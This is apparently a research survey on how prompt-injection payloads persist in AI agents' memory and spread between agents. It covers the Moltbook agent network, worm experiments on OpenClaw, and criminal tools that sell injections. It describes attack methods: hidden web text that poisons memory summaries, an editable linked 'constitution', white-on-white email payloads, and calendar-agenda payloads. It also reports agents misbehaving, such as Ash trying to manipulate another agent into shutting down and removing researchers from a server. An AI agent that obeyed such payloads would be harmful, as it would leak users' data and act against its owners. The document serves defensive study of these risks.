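Once an agent has stored a payload, it can keep working without the message that delivered it. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) demonstrated this on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep such summaries for up to a year.

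The attacker persuaded a user to give the assistant a link to a web page with hidden text. The text imitated the tags around the conversation so that the summarising model would treat the payload as part of its own instructions. The payload targeted only the summary, so it did not visibly affect the assistant's answer. In later sessions the assistant followed the stored instruction and silently sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

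Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Amazon's prompt-attack filter off, and Amazon replied that turning the filter on gives effective protection. The demonstration shows how a payload can get from a web page into an agent's standing instructions, but it gives no success rate.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that a stored payload does nothing until software loads it into an agent's context window while the agent still has powerful tools. Across three agent frameworks, they found that agents complied more with files loaded as part of the user's turn than with files loaded into the system prompt. Models treat the user's turn as a job to do now, even though a trained instruction hierarchy should make them give the system prompt priority. Many agents have a file that is loaded into the user's turn, a to-do list that the software makes them check at regular intervals.

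#### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages separately. They hid a payload in documents such as news articles and code to try to make an assistant store a false memory about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. In the set-up below, a separate program decides what to store and retrieve. The table gives percentages for memories meant to change an agent's actions, with later requests on a related topic. The last column covers only cases in which the agent had the memory in its context window.

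| Model | Memory stored | Memory retrieved | Memory acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5 | 95 | 80 |

Multiplying across each row gives about 3% for Claude and 63% for DeepSeek, close to the 3% to 66% that the researchers report for the whole sequence. Nearly all of Claude's protection comes at the first stage. Once a false memory is in place, Claude acts on it 60% of the time, presumably because the memory looks like an ordinary user preference. When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 managed their own memory, they stored the false one in over 90% of cases. When the later request was on an unrelated topic, the program retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time.

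The researchers also tried 25 payloads on each of the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 produced the false memory on each. They had picked payloads that had already worked, so the test confirms that the attack affects real products but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

The design of an agent's memory matters as well as its model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems using agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents did a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and one tool result in the first session contained a payload. The payload changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model tuned the payload to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

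The payload also multiplied inside a single agent's memory. When an agent acted on it, the record of that session could become a new memory containing the payload. With tuned payloads, 37% to 63% of sessions that retrieved the payload retrieved at least one of these later copies, so deleting the original entry would not have removed the payload.

Most of these agents started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand, the payload had to compete with them for retrieval, and it affected 0% to 45% of runs. These runs also mixed tasks from different areas, which weakens the effect.

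### The editable constitution

A stored payload can also be just a link. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using agents and trying to break them. Six agents operated on two Discord chat servers, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a command line, and permission to rewrite its own instruction files. Each also had an owner with administrative control, and the other researchers were non-owners, as strangers would be.

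A non-owner suggested to an agent called Ash that they jointly write a constitution, a set of rules for managing the chat server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the non-owner could keep editing it. The non-owner later added "holidays", days on which agents were to behave in special ways. On one of them, Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

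The non-owner then asked Ash whether it knew what day it was and suggested checking the constitution. Ash read the new text and followed it, trying to get another agent, Flux, to shut down by sending it a manipulative email. The non-owner also added a table of banned members with their alleged offences and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

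The constitution was harmless when Ash agreed to it. But Ash saved a link instead of the text, so it in effect accepted every later version too, and nobody had to inject anything into its memory again. A filter that checked the memory file would have found only a web address. A link is also easy to pass on intact. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the document without being told to. The payload could have spread only if those agents had adopted the document and shared it in turn.

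Cruder attempts failed in the same study. A researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update on the agent network Moltbook. The update contained encoded instructions that any agent reading it should email its identifier to an outsider and post a false warning about a data wipe. The agent decoded the text, recognised it as an attempt to steal data, and refused to post it. The constitution may have worked because it was introduced as a joint project, and the harmful parts were added after Ash had begun treating the document as its rules.

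Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and didn't measure rates. People also prompted most of what the agents did, including Ash's visit to the constitution on the test day.

### Worms on newer models

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, with 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw agents. An infected agent tried to get a new agent to write the payload into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at every start. It sent the payload directly, shared a link to a web page, or recommended a malicious skill. It had up to three attempts of eight turns each. The table shows how often, as a percentage of trials, the new agent stored the payload, carried out its harmful command after a restart, and passed the payload on in an ordinary conversation.

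| Model | Stored | Carried out | Passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 96 | 89 | 95 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92 | 85 | 89 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 61 | 63 | 56 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 66 | 62 | 64 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 48 | 55 | 40 |

Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, often refused the harmful command but still passed the payload on. An owner who checked only for damage would not notice that the agent was spreading the payload.

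In chains of up to five handovers, payloads that agents had to retype lasted three handovers on average, because each model paraphrased a little and the instructions became vaguer. Payloads behind a web link lasted 4.1, and those in a skill lasted 4.8. The attacker in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also avoids relying on assistants to copy the payload. Text passes between the personal assistants in that paper only when their users exchange documents. The payload tells an infected assistant to send each document it writes to an outside service, where the attacker's software inserts a fresh copy. In the larger simulations, this reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight handovers. The attacker had tuned the payload separately for each model. Blocking the assistants' access to unknown addresses would stop this version of the attack.

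Zha and Wang report that an instruction spread through three handovers between agents on different frameworks, with no human action after the first message. They tested only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their 100% compliance rates are weak evidence about current models.

Papadopoulos and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion, calling the risk "real but currently limited". They put six coding agents on a shared project. One agent had a system prompt that gave it a cause and the drive to spread it, and it could only message the others. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end. A plea for whale conservation spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which started a project on whale sounds. A call for AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents.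 When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, the cause rarely spread beyond that agent. Adding a short warning about such ideas to the system prompt gave almost complete protection.

Written rules did much less in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The strictest set, which told agents never to change their configuration files at a stranger's request, reduced the attacks' success rate from 65% to 37%. The payloads probably explain part of the difference. A cause unrelated to the project is easy to recognise once a model has been warned, whereas a setup step looks like part of the job. The rule and the payload also ended up in the same file, and models often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

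A warning may also fail once attackers adapt to it. Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimised warning to cut Kimi K2.6's rate of storing false memories to 6.2%, but an attack tuned against that warning raised the rate to 64.6%. With the same warning, the rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### From a test group to a network

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, so an infected MiniMax agent infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle and an infected Kimi agent infects 2. In this projection, at least 95% of the population ends up infected if owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37% to 58% if they clean half.

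The success rates come from trials, but the five contacts are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on that number. The outbreak dies out in the same model with one contact per cycle, the average success rate and the faster cleaning. The projection also treats every contact as a full attempt at infection, with three tries and eight turns. In a busy channel, other messages would compete with the payload, and a person might notice one agent telling another to edit its configuration. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory for these reasons.

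Most of the test groups also ran on a single model. If a third of the agents in the earlier example with *R* = 1.5 ran on a model that ignored the payload, and were spread evenly through the network, *R* would fall to 1.0 and the outbreak would stop growing. The mixture would help less if agents on the vulnerable model mostly talked to one another, as they might within a company that uses one product. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* makes the related point that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. A test group running on one model can show how easily a payload passes between two agents of the same kind, but not how far the payload would spread in a mixed group.

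The tests mostly left defences off too. OpenClaw has a sandbox that discards changes to an agent's files when the session ends, and no attack survived in Zhang and colleagues' tests with the sandbox on. None of the 82 public configuration files they could read had it enabled. The undefended test agents may therefore resemble many real OpenClaw agents, although owners who publish their configuration may not be typical. The OpenClaw success rates can't be assumed to apply to commercial assistants with filters and restricted network access.

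## What was measured on Moltbook, a social network for agents

The worm experiments used small groups of agents that researchers had set up. Since January 2026, OpenClaw agents belonging to thousands of people have been reading one another's posts on Moltbook. Several research groups counted the hostile posts there, and one tested whether agents would act on a stranger's post.

### How agents read the site

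Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. An agent joins when its owner gives it a link to the site's instructions. The security company Tenable describes three instruction files, which explain how to use the site's API (the interface through which programs send it commands), schedule regular visits, and send private messages.

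An agent visits Moltbook as part of OpenClaw's heartbeat, a to-do list it checks at regular intervals. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, while Tenable gives four hours. On each visit, the agent fetches a list of suggested activities from Moltbook's server and loads the newest posts, without anyone having to approve what it reads.

An audit by the security company Snyk (2026) warned about both the posts and the instructions that agents read. Strangers write the posts, and the instructions tell agents to act on them. Agents also keep fetching some of their instructions from the server, so whoever controls the server can change those instructions later. The agent Ash had the same problem with its editable constitution.

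OpenClaw agents often have broad access that an attacker could misuse. *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Permiso, describes owners who connect their agents to email, workplace chat and file storage, with the credentials stored in plain text files. Fortune (2026) reported that Willison had called Moltbook the most likely current candidate to cause a "Challenger disaster", an accident that follows ignored warnings, and prompt injection the most obvious risk.

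### The open database

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of the site's code. On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about what each visitor may read and change, but Moltbook's had none. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations, some of which contained keys for OpenAI accounts. An outsider with an agent's token could post as that agent.

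Anyone could also edit existing posts, which Wiz proved by changing one. Moltbook closed off the most sensitive data within two hours of the first report but left posts editable for another hour or so. Until then, an attacker could have added a payload to a popular post that agents were already loading. Wiz did not show that anyone had done this.

The database also showed that about 17,000 owners had registered the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A simple script could register more without limit. Permiso estimated that there were realistically 10,000 to 15,000 agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), a later analysis, found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts, but it counted accounts, and one owner can have many.

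### After Meta's purchase

Fortune reported that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired its two founders. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reports that Meta said it was interested in a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Within days of the purchase, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

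Moltbook is still running. For *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame sampled 24,538 posts from the site's launch to 1 October. By then Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, including 214,000 that it had verified and linked to a person. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten when the site first went viral. Posts about consciousness became rarer, and the share of posts about engineering and security roughly doubled. Exame does not attribute the change to Meta, since most of it came months after Meta bought the site.

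The main counts of hostile posts cover only Moltbook's first weeks, so they may not describe the site well now that a few automated accounts write half the posts.

### Counting hostile posts

Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research institute Simula, published the first count in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. They examined 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, a little under half of all posts at the time, and found that 506 (2.6%) had embedded instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them. One account, "thehackerman", wrote 60 of these posts. Nearly all 60 were identical, and they told agents to upvote the post and follow another account.

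10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, reported a much higher figure. The company used a language model to sort 228,684 posts, and the model marked 18.28% as harmful. It then divided these into three categories:

- 12.88% of all posts were manipulative, for example because they appealed to fear or demanded obedience
- 3.70% were toxic, meaning insults or harassment
- 1.48% were malicious, such as scams, credential theft or harmful commands

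The remaining 0.22% got no category. Staff checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, a category that 10a Labs says may be too broad. A security expert also reviewed the posts marked as malicious. The 1.48% figure is therefore much better supported than the headline figure, most of which comes from the least reliable category.

The 1.48% figure covers more than prompt injection. 10a Labs found 74 classes of malicious behaviour, and the largest was a scam involving automated trading signals. Other posts targeted agents directly. Some told them to install a stranger's skill or run a command whose purpose was hidden. Others offered free access to a language model through an outside server, whose owner could read every prompt and alter every answer.

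The malicious category also seems to leave out many injections. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator posted 7,179 times in two campaigns, including 4,999 posts in a single minute. The second campaign was 1,884 posts containing a fake system message that told agents to vote and follow. These posts would make up more than half of the malicious category, but the largest class in that category makes up only 6% of it. The model must have put most of them in another category, probably the manipulative one.

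Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained "action-inducing" language. They counted any post with at least one term from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to", so harmless instructions such as a recipe would also count. The figure is close to 10a Labs' 18.28% only by coincidence.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks. It found 15,915 attacks, which it put at about 4% of all content, and classed only 3.7% of these as prompt injection. That would be about 590 items, or 0.12% of everything searched.

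| Study | Material | Method | Human checks | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Text patterns | None described | 2.6% prompt injection |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Word list | None described | 18.4% action-inducing |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January–5 February | Text patterns | None described | About 4% attacks, 0.12% prompt injection |
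| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | Language model | About 400 posts, plus expert review of the malicious category | 18.28% harmful, 1.48% malicious |

#### Why the rates differ

The figures differ mostly because the studies define prompt injection differently. *Agents in the Wild* puts commands addressed to the site's own interface in a separate category, API injection, which makes up 61.5% of the attacks it counts. Riegler and Gautam counted the posts by "thehackerman", which contained such commands, as prompt injection. Adding the API injection and prompt injection categories in *Agents in the Wild* gives about 2.1% of all content, close to the Simula figure of 2.6%.

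Categories can also be loose within a single study. *Agents in the Wild* uses as its example of prompt injection a post that describes a flaw in the voting system and includes code to exploit it. That is closer to a bug report than to an instruction that overrides an agent's orders. In a separate scan of the same material, the researchers found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, such as telling them to ignore earlier instructions. This is almost nine times their count of prompt injections. Pattern matching can also count warnings as attacks, especially on a site where security is a popular topic, because a post that quotes an attack to warn others can match the same pattern.

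The attack rate also varied over time. In *Agents in the Wild*, attacks made up about 20% of content on the second day and then settled at around 4%. Thousands of posts arrived in a single minute, so a sample's rate depends heavily on whether it includes that minute and whether the researchers removed duplicates.

In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) reports an injection rate of 18.85% in one sample and 10.07% in a larger one, and attributes the difference to a single prolific agent. The first figure is doubtful because Keane reports 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%.

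#### What agents gave away

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) examined a different danger, agents exposing secrets. The researchers collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days and ran software over them to remove personal information. In doing so, they found that agents had posted API keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases on public pages. They did not count injections or establish why agents had posted these secrets.

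Their main experiment tested how learning from such posts would affect future models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the collection, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%. They concluded that Moltbook was probably closer to a "harmless slopocalypse" than to a catastrophe, though some risks remained. That conclusion is based on the effects of training, so it offers little reassurance to someone whose agent reads the site and has access to their mailbox.

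### Exposure and compromise

An agent is exposed to a payload when the text enters its context window, and compromised when it acts on that text. Counting posts measures neither exposure nor compromise, because many posts go unread. Zenity Labs found that spam in the largest community pushed an ordinary post out of the 15 newest within a minute. If agents visit every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, and read only the 15 newest posts, a post listed for one minute reaches about one agent in 30. The list of popular posts barely changed for weeks, so a payload in one of those would have reached far more agents.

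10a Labs says that it did not measure whether agents were compromised. Others treat a count of attempts as evidence of success. Simula's summary of its report calls manipulation between agents "both effective and scalable" because one account produced 86% of the manipulative content. That figure does not show that any agent obeyed the account.

Votes are not much better evidence. *Agents in the Wild* found that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts on average. It describes social engineering, such as urging agents to free themselves from human control, as the most effective kind of attack. But the top post had 730,718 upvotes in a data set with only 27,269 agents. The flaw in the voting system involved sending many votes at once, so the scores may reflect cheating more than persuasion.

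#### What agents wrote in reply

Replies give slightly better evidence of how agents reacted. *Agents in the Wild* reports that 4.9% of replies to attack posts were compliant, 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings to other agents, and 17.0% discussed the post as philosophy. Manik and Wang found that warnings were more common under posts with action-inducing language than under others. They identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which also appear in ordinary discussions of security.

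Neither study could observe what the agents did outside the site. An agent can reply that it agrees to an instruction and then do nothing, or follow the instruction without replying. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions it read.

### Getting agents to follow a link

Zenity Labs collected the best evidence on obedience by posting on Moltbook. Its researchers tried to get agents to open a link to a harmless website that logged each visit.

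The researchers first wrote a post by hand in the style of a prompt injection. It received five upvotes and a few visits before spam buried it. When they posted it again, the site suspended their account for duplication, and a reworded version got no response. They then moved to a laboratory set-up, where they copied Moltbook's list of new posts to their own server, replaced one post with a test post, and had OpenClaw agents read the copy. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

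These agents largely ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories that ended in an open question, and to posts about heartbeats, skills and other parts of an agent's set-up. The researchers chose posts about a network for coordinating agents. They then published variations of these posts on the live site from several accounts, which upvoted one another.

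The website recorded more than 1,600 visits in less than a week, from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. At least some agents on the live site evidently acted on a stranger's post, and the laboratory test suggests they did so because the post was interesting rather than because it gave an order. This result fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's prediction that attackers will turn from crude commands to plausible contexts.

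Internet addresses give only a rough count of agents, since several agents can share an address and a single agent can change its address. People and link-scanning software also open links on public websites, although Zenity Labs says its map includes only agents. Zenity Labs refers to over 1,000 agents in one place and hundreds in another. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts without opening the link, so the experiment gives no attack success rate.

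Opening a link is also a much smaller step than handing over a password. An agent browsing a forum may reasonably follow links, and can do so without breaking its owner's instructions. This still helps an attacker, because the linked page enters the agent's context window and can contain a payload of any length. Zenity Labs did not test whether the agents would have done something harmful after opening the link.

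Other agents also published their own versions of Zenity Labs' posts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could cascade through a network like this. The copied posts show that ideas spread on Moltbook, but nobody measured whether agents obeyed the copies and passed them on, as a cascade would require.

#### Attempts seen from the receiving end

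Permiso ran an agent called Rufio with the mission to "hunt things that hurt agents and their humans". When Rufio posted warnings about malicious skills, other accounts replied with prompt injections. One account, named "samaltman", tried to make Rufio delete its own account. Permiso kept receiving alerts about new attempts every few hours. It also found two accounts that combined injections with financial scams and shared a cryptocurrency wallet, which suggests a common operator.

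Rufio's experience shows that an active agent on Moltbook could expect attacks. Rufio recognised many of them, but it had orders to look for threats, so it was probably harder to fool than an ordinary assistant. Shapira and colleagues' agent refused to post a fake system update on Moltbook, but it too is a single case.

Some attacks took several steps. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that claimed its owner abused it and offered to reveal the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Agents attracted by this story could then find the account's other posts, which contained instructions to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency without confirmation. Several agents recognized the scheme and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs had not verified whether any transfer took place.

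A successful payload could also keep affecting an agent after it left Moltbook. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, analyzes how this could happen but doesn't report a case of it. Text from a post might end up in an agent's heartbeat file, and the agent would then treat it as part of its owner's to-do list. Entries in that list are short, which leaves little room for a caveat that would reveal the payload.

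### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion, plot against humanity or discuss their own consciousness. Reporters soon questioned how much of this came from the agents. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* cites CNBC's finding that people appeared to direct each post explicitly. An owner can tell an OpenClaw agent exactly what to publish, and Wiz found that a person could post through the API without an agent.

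Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who steps in makes the intervals irregular. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation σ of the intervals divided by their mean μ:

CoV = σ / μ

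Of 9,838 accounts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (a value below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (a value above 1). The rest were in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The test probably misses many autonomous agents, because a regular visit does not always lead to a post. Moltbook's instructions suggest posting only when an agent has something to share. Suppose an agent posts at each visit with probability *p*, independent of earlier visits. The intervals between its posts then have

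CoV = √(1 − *p*)

The agent would have to post at more than three quarters of its visits to get a value below 0.5. An agent that posts at one visit in five has a value of 0.89 and falls into the middle group, even if nobody intervenes. Values above 1 need another explanation, which might be human intervention or an agent posting in bursts when a topic suits it.

Li's main check uses the aftermath of the database leak, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but an owner who quickly reconnects an agent does not necessarily write its posts.

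Other evidence points to human direction. In *Agents in the Wild*, activity rose and fell with business hours in North America and Europe, and 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts. Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the worst manipulators had acted on instructions, not on their own initiative.

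People can direct an agent's comments without typing the text themselves. Exame found 651 comments that appeared to include leftover instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. A model presumably wrote those comments at someone's request. The blogger Scott Alexander asked a copy of Claude to take part, and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that its comments were much like all the others. This is one informal trial, but it shows that a model can produce typical Moltbook posts without a person dictating them.

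10a Labs argues that its findings hold regardless of who wrote the posts, because the danger comes from agents trusting what they read. This is right for the owner of an agent that reads a payload. People designed Zenity Labs' posts, and agents apparently still followed the link. Under the usual definitions, a payload typed by a person is an ordinary indirect injection rather than an agent-to-agent injection, but it can have the same effect on the agent that reads it.

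Authorship matters more for other claims. If people ordered most of the attacks, the posts are weak evidence that agents attack one another unprompted. The same doubt applies to the warnings, since Rufio warned other agents because Permiso had told it to hunt for threats. The number of potential victims also depends on how many accounts have a model reading the site. A script that only publishes spam can post many payloads but can't be hijacked by one, because it doesn't read posts.

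## Who sells hijacking instructions, and who buys them

Little evidence supports the February 2026 news reports that agents on Moltbook were selling one another prompts that worked like drugs. A Swedish website does sell prompts of this kind to people, and criminals advertise tools that write injections.

### Digital drugs on Moltbook

David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, wrote in *The emergent societal implications of AI agent swarms* on 2 February that Moltbook agents had set up marketplaces for "digital drugs". Reid defined these as prompt injections designed to alter another agent's identity or behaviour, but did not name a post, a price or a buyer. A longer version of the article, The Conversation's *Moltbook* (2026), added that aggressive bots could "in theory" use injections to take control of others. It gives no example of a sale. Its one example is a failed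 takeover, in which an account called JesusCrust submitted a psalm to the holy book of an agents' religion containing commands meant to rewrite parts of the group's website.

Tangermann quotes some of the posts in the Futurism article *Bots on Moltbook Are Selling Each Prompt Injection “Drugs” to Get “High”*. One agent wrote that the underground was "THRIVING". Another described "actual cognitive shifts" after taking digital psychedelics, and said its human had set up a drug store for it. If that is true, the supplier was the agent's owner rather than another agent. A third wrote that agents don't need substances because they get their thrills from financial data. None of these quotations mentions a payment.

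Tom's Guide's *From praising us to planning our downfall* describes "digital pharmacies" where agents distributed prompt injections, and other agents that warned their peers about them. Gutierrez Chavez (2026) called the episode bogus in Inc.'s *The Bogus Moltbook 'Drug' Episode Highlighted Another Critical Vulnerability in AI*, noting that agents can't really consume drugs, but treated prompt injection as a real weakness.

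None of these accounts documents a payment. The only evidence of changed behaviour is what the agents wrote about themselves, and a language model can write a convincing story about a drug trip without reading any special prompt. A log of what an agent did before and after it read the prompt would be better evidence.

Moltbook did have a busy trade in tokens. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that token transactions made up 62.8% of all posts. Most of the 115,648 agents that posted them did not hold conversations, and only 3.6% of agents did both. Among conversational posts, the largest topic was AI tools and coordination between agents, at 29%, while consciousness and identity accounted for 7%.

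#### Drug skills on ClawHub

The closest thing to an actual drug market for agents is a skill on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for OpenClaw agents. ClawHub's *Clawdrug* page advertises a "drug economy" in which agents publish drugs, take them and rate them in trip reports. Agents don't pay at any step, and the skill's file, which Implexa's *Clawdrug Agent Skill* reproduces, lists the cost as "free". Nobody has established whether the Moltbook posts were connected to the skill.

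When an agent takes a drug on Clawdrug, it sends some text to an outside server, which returns an altered version. This also leaves the agent's instructions unchanged. The outgoing text is probably the bigger concern for an owner, since a trip report includes both the agent's prompt and the resulting output. ClawHub's security scan marks the skill as suspicious.

A second skill, ClawHub's *Psychedelic Cognition*, is closer to Reid's definition because the agent loads the mind-altering text itself. ClawHub warns that it pressures the agent to "internalize" the change instead of treating it as a temporary style. The skill is free under an open licence and had 198 downloads. However, the person who installs a skill is usually the agent's owner, who is entitled to make the agent behave strangely.

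### Pharmaicy

In October 2025 Petter Rudwall, a Swedish creative director, opened Pharmaicy, a website that sells digital "drugs" for ChatGPT and Gemini. People have bought these modules, which are named after ketamine, cocaine, cannabis and other drugs. In El Observador's *Creó “drogas” para modificar las respuestas de ChatGPT y ahora las vende*, Rudwall explains that a module is a set of instructions that goes before the user's request, and that a user can paste it in at the start of a chat. The instructions describe a procedure, such as forcing together ideas from distant fields and then selecting the best results. Rudwall calls the word "drugs" a deliberate metaphor and says the modules do not remove a model's safeguards.

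Modules cost $30 to $70 in early 2026. An earlier article, dev.ua's *“High” for AI*, summarises a WIRED report and describes modest sales through Discord and word of mouth. It names two buyers, both in Stockholm. André Frisk, the technology chief of a PR firm, paid over $25 for a dissociative module and thought it made the chatbot more human. Nina Amjadi, who teaches AI, paid over $50 for the ayahuasca module and got unusually free-thinking answers to questions about business ideas. Her module cost five times as much as the popular cannabis one, which was therefore about $10.

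Infobae's *¿Se puede ‘drogar’ a la IA?* (2026) reports that a less impressed user, the musician Brandon Mason, got more daring song lyrics but concluded that the AI was just acting and that its answers were not always useful. All three users knew what they had given the chatbot, so their impressions are weak evidence that a module does more than a free request for surprising ideas.

People who buy Pharmaicy modules use them on their own chatbots, so the modules are not prompt injections. Rudwall imagines that agents will one day shop there for themselves. An agent that did this against its owner's wishes would be paying for text that overrides its instructions, which is roughly what the Moltbook stories described.

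### Tools for criminals

*Notes from Underground*, published by the email security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes advertisements for prompt injection tools on closed criminal forums. The advertised subscriptions start at around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that carry the injected instructions.

The email generator writes the payload in white text on a white background, so a mail agent reads it but the recipient doesn't see it. The calendar tool puts the payload in the meeting agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before anyone accepts it, so an agent that summarises the user's meetings may read the payload without the user doing anything. In Proofpoint's example, the text also includes a command for the agent to delete the instructions afterwards. Sellers also plan to hide payloads in advertisements on web pages, for instance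 in an image's written description.

Some of this may not work. Proofpoint doubts that agents will process the hidden text in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool puts it in the file. The same PDF contained only a sentence and no malicious code, so it unsurprisingly came up clean on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. A seller can honestly advertise that antivirus software misses the file, but that doesn't show whether an agent will obey it. Proofpoint doesn't give success rates or the number of buyers.

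#### What forum members discuss

Bitsight, another security company, followed 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. That figure combines three topics, so interest in injection alone may have grown more or less. Over the same period, all AI-related discussion grew by 45% and mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware mentions.

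Jailbreaking was still the largest topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. But skilled members were turning to models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which anyone can download, run on a rented server and strip of safety training. A criminal with such a model doesn't need to buy jailbreaks. The model is much less useful for hijacking a stranger's agent, because the stranger chose which model that agent runs on.

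One product Bitsight found, MONST3R-AI, is a hacking agent that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for its use. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Products like this use agents to attack ordinary computers. Selling them is a different business from selling text that hijacks other people's agents, although the count of AI-related posts includes both.

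The clearest evidence of paying customers comes from an older product, a brand of chatbot for criminals called WormGPT. A 2026 breach exposed the emails, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users. Mentions of such brands fell by 8.7% in Bitsight's data. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found great interest in these chatbots, but much of it came from people who asked for free access or speculated about the future. It also includes the observation that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

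### Malicious skills

Attackers who want to reach many agents often give their text away. Skills are a convenient way to distribute it because agents' owners install them willingly and agents load them as instructions.

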